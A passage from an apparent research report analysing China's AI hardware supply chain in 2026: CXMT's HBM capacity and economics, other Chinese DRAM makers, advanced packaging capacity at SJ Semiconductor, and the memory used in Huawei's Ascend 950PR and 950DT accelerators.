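In early 2026 several outlets reported that CXMT would use 20% of its capacity, or about 60,000 wafers a month, for HBM3. That is twice what Wang and colleagues expect for the end of the year.

The reports appear to come from one Korean newspaper, MK. *China's Largest Memory Manufacturer, CXMT, Plans to Allocate a "Large Chunk"* (Zuhair) cited MK for both numbers, and a copy of the article on SemiWiki (2026) is dated 10 February. In May the Korean site Digital Today repeated the numbers, citing Tom's Hardware and other foreign media, so it may have been repeating MK's claim indirectly rather than confirming it. In November, Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* repeated the 20% figure. It also described CXMT's share sale as a plan to raise $4.2 billion, although CXMT had completed the sale in July and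 raised about twice as much.

The 60,000 may have been calculated from CXMT's total capacity rather than from a separate count of HBM wafers. In October 2025 DIGITIMES had reported that this capacity could reach 290,000 to 300,000 wafers a month in 2026, and 20% of 300,000 is 60,000.

DDR brought in 32% of CXMT's 2025 revenue and LPDDR 66%, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*. Wang and colleagues put the combined share at roughly 99%. HBM can therefore have earned no more than one or two percent of revenue that year, but this doesn't rule out a plan to expand HBM production in 2026.

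The state of CXMT's factories is better evidence. Its plants in Hefei and Beijing were already at full capacity, and its new ones in Shanghai would not start production until 2027, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. To reach 60,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026, CXMT would probably have had to convert lines making its most profitable products to a memory it could not yet produce reliably. In April DIGITIMES reported that mass production of HBM3 was unlikely in 2026, and in July an industry official told The Korea Times that HBM's contribution to CXMT's revenue was negligible.

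The 20% could still be a genuine long-term goal. Wang and colleagues forecast the same share, but for the end of 2028.

### What a wafer earns as HBM and as commodity DRAM

CXMT gets much less memory from a wafer when it makes HBM, because HBM dies are larger and more of them fail. Wang and colleagues say that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits per wafer from commodity DRAM. HBM therefore has to sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue from each wafer.

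This comparison assumes that a wafer yields either 1,500 GB of commodity DRAM or 500 GB of HBM. These are round numbers, and only their ratio matters. In July Reuters reported that Samsung was charging about $1,240 for a 64 GB server memory module, or $19 per gigabyte, and that CXMT was charging more. CXMT has not published a price for its HBM, so the table uses three possible prices: the one Epoch AI uses for smuggled memory, a rough estimate of what an ordinary foreign customer pays, and the Shenzhen broker's quote from November.

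| Use of the wafer | Memory | Price per GB | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity server DRAM | 1,500 GB | $19 | $29,000 |
| HBM at Epoch AI's price | 500 GB | $15 | $7,500 |
| HBM at $1,000 per 24 GB stack | 500 GB | $42 | $21,000 |
| HBM at $4,000 per 24 GB stack | 500 GB | $167 | $83,000 |

The two uses bring in equal revenue when HBM sells for about $58 per gigabyte, or $1,400 for a 24 GB stack. CXMT would need a higher price to make equal profit, since HBM also requires base dies, stacking and longer tests. The ratio of three may also be too low for CXMT, whose HBM yields are far below those of its competitors. If each wafer yielded only 300 GB of working HBM, the break-even price would rise to about $2,300 a stack. But the wafers CXMT gives up for HBM might earn less than $29,000 each, which would lower the break-even price, because most of its sales are phone memory, which sells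 for less per gigabyte than server modules.

In June, Wang and colleagues had good reason to say that commodity DRAM was more profitable for CXMT. That is less clear at late-2026 prices. CXMT would not receive the full price that smugglers charge, but one of Reuters' sources expected the company's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products. At $2,000 a stack, a wafer of HBM would bring in more than a wafer of server DRAM if it yielded 500 GB, but less if it yielded 300 GB.

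CXMT has little financial need to take that chance. Its operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely because of higher prices. Average prices rose roughly 57% from the previous quarter, while the amount of memory it shipped rose 11%. It earned 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion) in the first half of the year, after a loss of 2.3 billion yuan a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026).

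Long-term contracts also commit CXMT's wafers to server DRAM. ByteDance agreed in July to buy more than $7 billion of it over five years, and Tencent signed a similar deal for more than $3 billion in June. Customers have booked CXMT's output through the end of 2027, according to a DIGITIMES report cited in The Investor's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory*. Kim Yang-paeng, of a South Korean state research institute, told The Investor that US controls add to this demand, because Chinese companies that can't buy the newest American accelerators build less advanced servers, which need more DDR5 rather than more HBM.

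This could change when the shortage ends, which may not happen until after 2028. Cheaper commodity DRAM would make HBM more attractive by comparison, but it would also leave CXMT with less money for new factories.

### The share sale

CXMT began trading on the Shanghai stock exchange on 27 July 2026. It sold shares at 8.66 yuan each, raising 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), or 57.6 billion after costs, according to the offering notice in China Securities Journal (2026). An option to issue extra shares could have raised the total before costs to 66.6 billion yuan.

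In its prospectus, CXMT had assigned only 29.5 billion yuan, to three projects. According to the newsletter Tech Buzz China Insider, 13 billion was for better DRAM technology, 7.5 billion for upgrading wafer lines and 9 billion for research on future DRAM. Wang and colleagues found no HBM project among the three and concluded that the sale mainly strengthens CXMT's ordinary DRAM business.

That is a fair reading of the prospectus, but it doesn't show that CXMT is neglecting HBM. The Shanghai stacking plant is not one of the three projects, so CXMT is clearly funding some HBM investment separately. CXMT also raised about 28 billion yuan more than the projects need. The Investor reports that some of this will support working capital, but that CXMT has not said how it will divide the money.

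CXMT may also prefer not to draw attention to HBM, because publicity about memory for Huawei's accelerators could revive the shelved proposal to add CXMT to the Entity List. A US interagency committee had approved the proposal, according to Reuters.

CXMT's first-half profits were larger than its share sale, so it can afford to build HBM lines. Equipment, yields and its own priorities are more likely than money to limit its HBM production.

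### Pressure to make more HBM

Government investors have a lot of influence over those priorities. Wang and colleagues calculate that state funds, including the national chip fund and those of Hefei and Anhui province, still hold well over 30% of CXMT after the listing. Hefei's funds paid for about 80% of the project's first phase in 2016 and kept their stake while accumulated losses reached 36.65 billion yuan. Shareholders who waited almost ten years for a profit might accept lower returns on HBM if the government wanted more accelerators.

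Wang and colleagues included government influence in their forecast of 100,000 wafers in 2028, so the forecast isn't evidence that the pressure works. Results so far are mixed. Reuters reports that Chinese authorities have asked CXMT and YMTC to serve domestic customers first, but that request is about who gets the memory, not which kind the companies make.

CXMT has also confronted Huawei, its most important potential HBM customer. It raised Huawei's prices for months and refused to lower them. In June it ordered engineers from SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, to leave its research area in Hefei. SiCarrier's executives blamed the order on the dispute between CXMT and Huawei. Several other Chinese firms complained to the industry ministry about memory prices. If CXMT can resist Huawei on price, it may also be able to resist demands to make more HBM than it wants to.

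*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links CXMT's decision to China's memory shortage. At such low yields, early production makes more sense as a way to learn or meet a national need than to earn money quickly.

Alibaba also has influence over CXMT, as a shareholder and a major customer. Its chip unit, T-Head, could use CXMT's HBM, but its cloud business buys large amounts of server DRAM. Alibaba therefore has reason to want more of both, and it may not push CXMT to favour HBM.

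### The other Chinese makers

In July 2026 Baek and An, analysts at the South Korean firm Hana Securities, described CXMT as the only Chinese DRAM maker aiming to mass-produce HBM3 or newer. Several others have large DRAM plans, some of which might eventually include HBM. The table's last column comes from a model by the investment research firm Citrini, described in the Tom's Hardware article *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*.

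| Company | What it has shown | What it plans | Citrini's DRAM forecast for 2030 (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC and its subsidiary XMC | Flash memory in volume, using hybrid bonding; its own DRAM design | DRAM in half of YMTC's third Wuhan plant from 2027; HBM with a partner | 200,000 |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | A finished factory building | DRAM production in that factory | 140,000 |
| JHICC, Fujian province | Small batches of low-grade DRAM | Equipment for its first 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | 120,000 |

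YMTC is the strongest of these. It has run large memory factories for years, and since the United States put it on the Entity List in 2022, it has replaced around half of its equipment with Chinese machines, according to Reuters. Citrini's model includes 50,000 DRAM wafers a month from YMTC and XMC in 2026, but Nikkei Asia's sources expect the new plant to start only in 2027, so the 50,000 is probably capacity still under construction.

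Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Under the wafer forecast above, XMC would then make 3,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, 5,500 at the end of 2027 and 10,000 at the end of 2028, all for Huawei. The 2026 figure matches the bonding equipment that XMC reportedly bought, though the purchase doesn't prove output. The later figures rest only on the assumed ratio.

SwaySure is backed by Huawei, and JHICC made its small batches with Huawei's help, according to Nikkei Asia's *China makes inroads in DRAM chips in challenge to Samsung and Micron*. Both are on US blacklists, JHICC since 2018 and SwaySure since December 2024, which makes it harder for them to equip their fabs. JHICC has made little progress because of sanctions and patent disputes, according to Sinolytics' June 2026 analysis, *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight*.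 Huawei has not named the maker of the HBM it ships, so one of these companies could be involved, but neither has publicly shown a working HBM stack.

Citrini says the government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with JHICC, SwaySure and XMC. This would help them make commodity DRAM long before it helped them make HBM, which CXMT itself still struggles to produce. But if they made more commodity DRAM for Chinese phones and computers, CXMT could use more of its own wafers for HBM.

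### Projections for 2030

Epoch AI writes that analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, that China as a whole could reach 1.4 million wafers a month, and that more than 30% of CXMT's wafers could go to HBM.

The national figure matches Citrini's model, which totals 1.41 million wafers a month, with 950,000 for CXMT and 460,000 for the companies in the table above. The CXMT figure is 2.7 times the company's expected capacity at the end of 2026. Other forecasts for CXMT are much lower. Counterpoint Research says CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it only by 2035. Reuters' sources said two plants under construction and a third under discussion would raise CXMT's capacity above 600,000 wafers a month.

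Citrini's figure also requires CXMT's growth to accelerate suddenly after 2028. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add 70,000 to 85,000 wafers a month each year through 2028. To get from 500,000 to 950,000 in the following two years, it would have to add 225,000 a year. At 80,000 a year, it would end 2030 with 660,000, close to the lower forecasts.

Chinese DRAM output depends heavily on access to lithography machines. Citrini expects the Chinese toolmaker SMEE to begin volume production of immersion machines in late 2026 or early 2027 and SiCarrier to follow in 2028. It thinks lithography will no longer limit Chinese DRAM after that. Tom's Hardware points out that neither company has delivered a commercial immersion machine and doubts that Chinese tools will produce much DRAM before the early 2030s. Until then CXMT needs foreign machines, and a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, could cut off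 its supply. Even without the law, manufacturers such as ASML can't quickly increase production. CXMT would also need thousands of experienced engineers to go from three large factories to six or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*.

Epoch AI extrapolated the HBM share for 2030 from the shares implied by the forecast of Wang and colleagues (8.6%, 13.1% and 20%), continuing the trend to about 26% in 2029 and 32% in 2030. Those three shares are themselves predictions, so the 2030 figure is not evidence of what CXMT has decided to do.

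The next table shows how many wafers CXMT would start for HBM each month at the end of 2030, given three possible wafer totals and three possible HBM shares.

| CXMT's total capacity | 20% for HBM | 26% for HBM | 32% for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (no growth after 2028) | 100,000 | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| 660,000 (growth continues at 80,000 a year) | 132,000 | 172,000 | 211,000 |
| 950,000 (Citrini) | 190,000 | 247,000 | 304,000 |

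The highest number, 304,000, corresponds to Epoch AI's statement that CXMT could increase its HBM capacity tenfold. The middle row is more plausible because it matches what Reuters and Counterpoint report about CXMT's plans. It would still mean four to seven times as many HBM wafers as Wang and colleagues expect at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI also tests a deliberately optimistic case in which China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That gives 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2026. At the same share, Citrini's figure of 1.41 million DRAM wafers a month would give 423,000 for HBM, and about 138,000 of those would have to come from YMTC, XMC, SwaySure and JHICC.

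Yields could matter as much as any of these expansion plans. CXMT would get as many working stacks from 100,000 wafers at a 50% yield as from 200,000 at 25%, without building another factory.

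## Could packaging limit accelerator output before memory does?

Memory will probably limit Chinese accelerator output before packaging does, at least through 2028. The packaging lines that assembled Huawei's roughly 800,000 Ascends in 2025 could have packaged more than a million 950DTs, several times as many as Chinese HBM can supply in 2026. The greater risk comes from Huawei's next accelerators, the 960 and 970, which need much larger packages than the 950. The leading Chinese packaging company had only just developed a process for packages that large by mid-2026.

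### How dies and stacks become one package

To make interposers, the packaging company forms copper TSVs in a blank silicon wafer and prints layers of wiring on top. A single exposure can print at most about 850 mm², an area chipmakers call a reticle, so a larger interposer requires several exposures that line up exactly.

The company also covers the processor wafers with solder bumps, tests each die with probes and cuts out the good ones. SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of China's leading company in this field, describes bumps 12 micrometres wide and 20 micrometres apart, with hundreds of thousands on one chip.

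Machines then place the processor dies and finished HBM stacks on the interposer and melt the solder to join them, and resin fills the gaps. The company glues the wafer to a stiff carrier, grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows, and cuts it into individual interposers. It solders each one to a substrate, the small circuit board at the base of the package, and tests the finished accelerator.

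Heat causes many of the failures. Silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts, so the assembly bends as it warms and cools. If it bends too far, some bumps miss their contacts and others merge with their neighbours. At this stage solder and resin hold the memory stacks in place, and removing a stack can easily break it. A failure therefore usually destroys HBM that had passed every earlier test, along with the processor dies.

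To make 1 million working accelerators with four stacks each, at the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would need:

- packages started: 1,000,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250,000
- stacks used: 1,250,000 × 4 = 5,000,000
- stacks lost: 250,000 × 4 = 1,000,000

At $1,000 a stack, the lost memory would cost $1 billion. Raising the packaging yield to 90% would give Huawei 12.5% more accelerators from the same memory.

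### Why Huawei's roadmap makes packaging harder

Huawei plans to double the computing power of its accelerators with the 960 and again with the 970, but SMIC can't make transistors much denser in that time. According to Epoch AI, the 950 and 960 use the same SMIC process, and the 970 will probably use one that is only 20% denser. Most of the improvement has to come from larger processor dies, more dies per accelerator, or both.

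The 950 has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each. If computing power rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the 960 needs about 1,600 mm² of processor silicon and the 970 about 2,670 mm² (3,200 ÷ 1.2). The next table adds 100 mm² for each HBM stack and assumes that the 960 and 970 use eight stacks each. The number of processor dies in each is a guess.

| Accelerator | Processor dies | Stacks | Total silicon | Likely interposer | Packaging yield | Stacks lost per working accelerator |
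|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2 × 665 mm² | 8 | 2,130 mm² | 3 reticles | 80% | 2.0 |
| 950DT | 2 × 400 mm² | 4 | 1,200 mm² | 2 reticles | 87% | 0.6 |
| 960 | 4 × 400 mm² | 8 | 2,400 mm² | 4 reticles | 77% | 2.5 |
| 970 | 6 × 445 mm² | 8 | 3,470 mm² | 5 reticles | 73% | 2.9 |

The interposer sizes leave at least 15% of the area for gaps and the smaller input/output dies. The yields in the table are based on each part joining successfully about 97.8% of the time, the rate implied by the 80% yield assumed for the 910C, which has ten parts in its package. Real yields could fall faster as packages grow, because larger interposers bend more, but they could also improve with practice. Huawei would need less silicon if it raised clock speeds or improved the design.

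Each failure also costs more as packages grow. At the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 a stack, a failed 950DT would waste $16,000 of memory, and a failed 960 would waste $32,000.

The 960 may also be too big for the silicon interposers that China now makes in volume. SJ Semiconductor puts its limit for mass production at about three reticles, which is enough for the 910C and 950DT. In the first half of 2026 it finished developing a process for packages of up to six reticles, which connects neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. It has validated its silicon-bridge technology but doesn't yet list it as in production. Huawei originally planned the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but in September 2026 it moved the training version up to the first quarter of that year, as Peddie reported. If Huawei keeps to the new date, it leaves little time to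 bring the six-reticle process up to a good yield. Huawei could instead put two smaller interposers on one substrate, but the connection between the two halves would be slower.

### Who packages Chinese accelerators?

In 2024, SJ Semiconductor earned about 85% of China's revenue from 2.5D packaging, which joins chips side by side on an interposer. The figure comes from the company's prospectus, as summarised in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), a report for the brokerage Huaan Securities. SMIC founded SJ Semiconductor with the packaging firm JCET and sold its 55.87% stake for $397 million in 2021.

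One customer, identified only as "customer A", provided 74.4% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in the first half of 2025, up from 40.6% in 2022, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). Huawei is the most likely candidate because it is the largest Chinese accelerator designer, but this is a guess. If customer A is Huawei, then Huawei already has priority access to most of China's best packaging lines.

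Other companies are trying to catch up. TrendForce reports that JCET is speeding up mass production of its own technology for joining several dies, and that Tongfu Microelectronics has gained experience by working with AMD. Patel and colleagues say both are also building capacity to make TSVs and stack dies for CXMT's HBM, so memory and accelerators may compete for some of the same engineers and machines. They add that Huawei wants to own packaging as well as processor and memory production.

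Epoch AI calls packaging a relative strength for China because JCET, Tongfu and a third large firm, Huatian, have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Most of that experience is in simpler packages. SJ Semiconductor's 85% share of China's 2.5D revenue in 2024 left at most 15% for all other companies in the country, including those three. Epoch AI's assessment comes from a discussion of Huawei's plans to stack processor dies around 2030, and it includes no figures for packaging capacity.

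Wang and colleagues also expect packaging to be more manageable than making DRAM dies, since CXMT's packaging partners face fewer export controls. But they are discussing how CXMT builds HBM stacks, a separate step from joining those stacks to a processor. Their view is at most indirect evidence about accelerator packaging, though the two steps share some companies and tools.

### How many accelerators could Chinese packaging lines make?

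Huawei's past output implies a minimum for existing packaging capacity. Patel and colleagues put its 2025 output at 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 older Ascends, presumably 910Bs. If whole interposers cover 70% of a 300 mm wafer, one wafer provides about 19 interposers for the 910C or 29 for the 910B. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei's 2025 output would have taken about 50,000 wafers, or 4,100 a month. The same number of wafers could have supplied interposers for about 1.1 million 950DTs, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 in 2026.

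This calculation assumes that Chinese companies packaged all the Ascends. It leaves out accelerators from Cambricon and others, so total capacity was probably higher.

SJ Semiconductor is expanding well beyond that level. An 8.4 billion yuan project will add capacity for 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging, according to 陈 and 李. Another project will add 4,000 wafers a month for stacking chips vertically. The company's stock market listing in April 2026 raised about 5 billion yuan, all for these two projects. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) links the listing to a wider push by Beijing into advanced packaging.

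The table converts the planned 16,000 wafers a month into accelerators, with an 80% yield for every model.

| Accelerator | Assumed interposer | Interposers per wafer | Accelerators a year from all 16,000 wafers | Accelerators a year from a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 1,700 mm² | 29 | 4.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 910C | 2,550 mm² | 19 | 2.9 million | 730,000 |
| 960 | 3,400 mm² | 14 | 2.2 million | 540,000 |
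| 970 | 4,250 mm² | 11 | 1.7 million | 420,000 |

The column for all 16,000 wafers is an upper bound, because the project also covers a type of 3D package used in phones and watches and because SJ Semiconductor has customers besides accelerator designers.

Even so, the expansion looks large enough for the memory China is likely to have in 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese HBM will support just under 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei accelerators that year, or roughly a million 960s. Packaging those would take about 7,400 wafers a month. Epoch AI also assumes that 35% of CXMT's HBM will go to other companies. If they use it in similar packages, the total rises to about 11,000 wafers a month. Existing lines could handle 4,100 of these, and less than half of SJ Semiconductor's planned expansion would cover the rest.

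### How does this compare with TSMC?

TSMC's packaging business is much larger. SJ Semiconductor had only about 8% of worldwide 2.5D revenue in 2024, TrendForce reports.

Nvidia's production gives an idea of TSMC's packaging volume. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell has two dies of about one reticle each and eight HBM stacks, so its interposer probably covers three to four reticles. If all 5.9 million were that size and none failed, Nvidia alone would need 26,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. Its newer Rubin packages may be larger, and TSMC has other customers. SJ Semiconductor's whole planned expansion would therefore supply at most about 60% of what Nvidia would need in 2026.

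TSMC also makes larger packages, and its roadmap goes from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. SJ Semiconductor's six-reticle process, once in production, would only match the size that TSMC offers now. The company says its silicon-interposer technology is not a generation behind the world's leaders, and that may be true of the basic method.

### Is packaging already in short supply?

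SJ Semiconductor's results suggest that it had spare capacity in early 2026. Its revenue from multi-chip packaging grew only 2.6% year over year in the first half of 2026. It put new equipment into service in the same period, and depreciation on new capacity helped raise its costs by 9.8%. If a lack of packaging lines had been holding back its customers, the new equipment should have increased that revenue by more than 2.6%.

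The most likely explanation is a shortage of something else. SJ Semiconductor says core materials for multi-chip packaging are in tight supply, but doesn't name them. They could be substrates, which would be a packaging bottleneck, or HBM, which would support the view that memory limits output first. The company buys its own raw materials, while customers supply the processor wafers, so substrates or chemicals are at least as plausible as HBM.

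Huawei's product mix could also explain the weak growth. In early 2026 it was selling the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM. A package without HBM needs a smaller interposer, or perhaps none, and would bring in less revenue. Huawei may also have moved some work to its own lines or to JCET and Tongfu.

US restrictions could make equipment a bigger problem later. SJ Semiconductor has been on the Entity List since December 2020, which restricts even American tools that other Chinese companies can buy freely. The company warns that production could suffer if suppliers can't get licences and Chinese replacements arrive late. It is testing Chinese machines for grinding and cutting, and some of them have reached trial production.

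Chinese packaging companies as a whole show little sign of having lost access to bonding tools. Most are outside the export controls, and Epoch AI notes that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of advanced bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Those sales are only a rough guide, since interposer assembly with solder bumps doesn't need Besi's most advanced machines.

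### When could packaging become the limit?

Epoch AI says its output estimates through 2028 become upper bounds if packaging or processor dies run short before HBM. For Huawei's 960, low yield on very large packages is the more likely cause of lower output. If only half the packages worked, making a million working 960s would take 16 million HBM stacks instead of 10 million. Memory would still appear to be the scarce input, but improving packaging yield would be the quickest way to get more accelerators from the available memory.

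A shortage of packaging lines is more likely by 2030 if Chinese memory production grows very fast. In its optimistic case of 600,000 HBM wafers a month, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. It assumes Huawei will be making a future accelerator, the 980, with eight times the computing power of the 950, so this output would require roughly 3 to 4.5 million 980s. Packaging them would take 28,000 to 42,000 wafers a month even if the 980's package were no larger than the 970's, compared with about 20,000 from existing lines and SJ Semiconductor's 16,000-wafer expansion.

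The company began building a 9.8 billion yuan plant in Jiangyin in May 2026 and a 10 billion yuan plant for vertically stacked chips in Shanghai in June. If the Jiangyin plant gets as much capacity per yuan as the 8.4 billion yuan project, it would add about 19,000 wafers a month. That would bring the total to 39,000, near the top of the range, but only if accelerators used nearly all of it.

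## Can accelerators be built with other kinds of memory?

Huawei already sells an accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, that probably contains no HBM, and CXMT can easily make enough memory for it. The 950PR has the same processor die as the 950DT but generates answers two to three times more slowly, so it is best suited to prefill, recommendation systems and jobs that can wait. Huawei and CXMT are also working on stacked memory that doesn't follow the HBM standard, but they have disclosed only research so far.

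### What is HiBL 1.0?

In 2025 Xu described HiBL 1.0, the 950PR's memory, as a low-cost HBM that was more cost-effective than HBM3E, but did not explain how it is built. News reports, such as 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026), usually call it HBM, as Huawei does.

Epoch AI thinks HiBL 1.0 is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, for several reasons. Its bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, half that of the 910C. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows what look like memory modules above and below the processor dies, too far away for HBM. Huawei also began mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

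Another clue is that the cheaper grade of the 950PR has exactly seven-eighths of the full version's capacity and bandwidth. That would make sense if the full version had eight equal modules and Huawei left out or disabled one. Each module would then deliver 0.2 TB/s, less than a stack of HBM2. At about 8.5 gigabits per second per connection, LPDDR5X could reach the full version's 1.6 TB/s with about 1,500 connections, not many more than a single HBM3 stack has.

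Epoch AI also considers a custom design that CXMT might have developed for Huawei alone, which wouldn't have to follow an industry standard. Epoch AI calls LPDDR likely when it discusses the design, but assumes it in its production estimate. The type of memory affects supply because a custom stack with TSVs would need some of the same scarce tools as HBM, while CXMT makes LPDDR on its ordinary production lines.

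If HiBL 1.0 is LPDDR, memory will hardly limit production of the 950PR. A million of them would need 128 million GB, or about 85,000 wafers at 1,500 GB per wafer. That is 2% of what CXMT can process in a year.

Other Chinese companies have built accelerators without HBM. Cambricon's older MLU370-X8 uses LPDDR5, and the MTT S4000 from the chip designer Moore Threads uses GDDR6, a fast memory made for graphics cards. Their bandwidths, about 0.6 and 0.8 TB/s, are less than half of the 950PR's. Epoch AI compares the 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same peak rate in 4-bit arithmetic and uses GDDR7 with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch suspects that American AI companies may be using that card for prefill.

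### How the 950PR and 950DT divide the work

An operator with both versions can use the 950PR to process each prompt and then send the resulting KV cache to a 950DT, which generates the answer. The transfer takes little time. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950's interconnect at 1 TB/s in each direction, so sending a 1 GB cache would take about a millisecond if nothing else was using the link.

The number of 950PRs an operator can use this way depends on the length of prompts and answers. Suppose a model with 80 billion weights (80 GB) needs a 1 GB cache for each user. A 950PR takes about 1.6 seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt. A 96 GB 950DT has room for 16 users and generates a token for each of them every 0.024 seconds, so it finishes 16 answers of 1,000 tokens every 24 seconds, or one every 1.5 seconds. The operator would therefore need about one 950PR for each 950DT.

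When answers are 10,000 tokens long, as is common for models that reason at length, one 950PR could supply at least nine 950DTs. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more 950PRs than 950DTs in 2026. Unless customers mostly have long prompts and short answers, many 950PRs will have to run recommendation systems or do decode themselves.

### What slower memory costs

Decode reads the weights and every user's cache once per token. If they fill the accelerator's memory, then:

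time per token = memory capacity ÷ memory bandwidth

The table applies this to the same 80 GB model, again with 1 GB of cache per user. It uses Huawei's peak bandwidths, so real accelerators would be slower.

| Accelerator | Users at once | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, 128 GB | 48 | 0.080 s | 12.5 | 600 |
| 950DT, 96 GB | 16 | 0.024 s | 42 | 670 |
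| 950DT, 144 GB | 64 | 0.036 s | 28 | 1,780 |

Each user of the 950PR waits more than three times as long as a user of the 96 GB 950DT. The 950PR still produces nearly as many tokens in total, because it can serve three times as many users at once. It is therefore a poor choice for a chatbot or coding assistant but a reasonable one for processing documents overnight.

Serving more users at once helps less as conversations get longer and each user's cache grows. Once the caches are much larger than the weights, bandwidth determines the total output, and the 950DT's advantage approaches 2.5 times.

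The 950PR loses less in training, where most of the arithmetic is multiplication of large blocks of numbers, which uses each byte many times. To keep its processor busy, a 950PR must perform about 625 operations per byte it reads (1,000 teraFLOPS ÷ 1.6 TB/s), compared with 250 for a 950DT. Large multiplications can exceed both figures. The steps between them, such as rescaling intermediate results, perform only a few operations per byte, so they take 2.5 times as long on the 950PR. If such steps account for 20% of the training time on a 950DT, training takes 30% longer on a 950PR.

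### Who makes HiZQ 2.0?

Downing (2026) reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that the maker of HiZQ 2.0, the 950DT's memory, was still unknown in late November 2026. Xu called the memory proprietary, which could mean that Huawei designed the base die or the interface and bought the DRAM dies from someone else.

CXMT is the obvious candidate to supply the 950DT's memory, because it had reportedly sent Huawei samples of HBM3 by October 2025. But the chip's specifications also fit Korean memory. Four standard HBM3E stacks would provide either of its listed capacities and more than enough bandwidth. Huawei describes the memory as its own, but that doesn't rule out Korean stacks. It also described the Ascend 960's memory as its own, and Stan later covered the report that the 960DT would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix stacks.

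According to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, which are groups of accelerators joined into one system by fast links. Xu had said these SuperPoDs would contain 950DTs. Even if each had only one cabinet of 64, Huawei would have needed at least 64,000 accelerators, and 320,000 HBM stacks at an 80% packaging yield. CXMT was reportedly making only small quantities of HBM3E at the time. Either Huawei had another source of HBM, or many of these systems contain 950PRs, which Xu had also planned to sell in SuperPoD servers.

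Every estimate of Huawei's output depends on who makes HiZQ 2.0, the 950DT's memory. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and XMC supply most of this memory in 2026 and that smugglers supply the rest. If CXMT makes it, each 950DT on the market is evidence that CXMT's production works, and Huawei's output should rise as CXMT's yield improves. If the stacks are Korean, sales of the 950DT are not evidence about CXMT's production, and tighter enforcement could cut off the supply. The maker could also be a Chinese company that has announced no HBM, such as the Huawei-backed SwaySure, in which case current estimates omit a source of supply. A teardown could settle much of this, as it did for the 910C.

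### Huawei's five-wafer memory

Huawei is also developing a custom HBM, made by bonding five wafers together, with 4,096 data connections. It will present the design in February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in San Francisco. The HBM4 standard has half as many connections and independent channels, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026).

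With more connections, a stack can deliver the same bandwidth while running each connection more slowly. An eight-stack Ascend 970 needs 1.8 TB/s from each stack. A stack with 4,096 connections could deliver that at 3.5 gigabits per second per connection, about the speed of HBM2E. With HBM3's 1,024 connections, each would have to run at 14 gigabits per second. A very wide interface could therefore suit CXMT, whose HBM3E reportedly performs more like HBM3. Huawei has not disclosed the design's actual speed.

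The stack also contains memory controllers, the circuits that schedule reads and writes and normally take up space on the processor. Moving them into the stack lets a designer fit the memory to one processor (李, 2026, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*). Nvidia is developing a similar design and claims that it leaves 25% more of the processor die for computing. Huawei would benefit from the extra space because SMIC cannot match the density of TSMC's newest chips.

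To bond two wafers, the manufacturer covers each with an insulating layer that contains tiny copper pads, then polishes the surface almost perfectly flat. It lines up the wafers face to face and presses them together so that the insulating layers stick. Heat makes the copper pads expand and fuse. The manufacturer then grinds one wafer thin from the back, exposes its TSVs, and adds the next wafer in the same way. It cuts the bonded wafers into individual stacks only at the end.

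Copper pads can be much closer together than solder bumps, which would merge when melted if they were that close. For illustration, bumps 40 micrometres apart allow 625 connections per square millimetre, while pads 4 micrometres apart allow 62,500. Huawei has not published its own spacing. But these connections run between the layers of the stack. To carry 4,096 data signals to the processor, Huawei would also need an interposer with finer wiring, or would have to place the memory directly on the processor.

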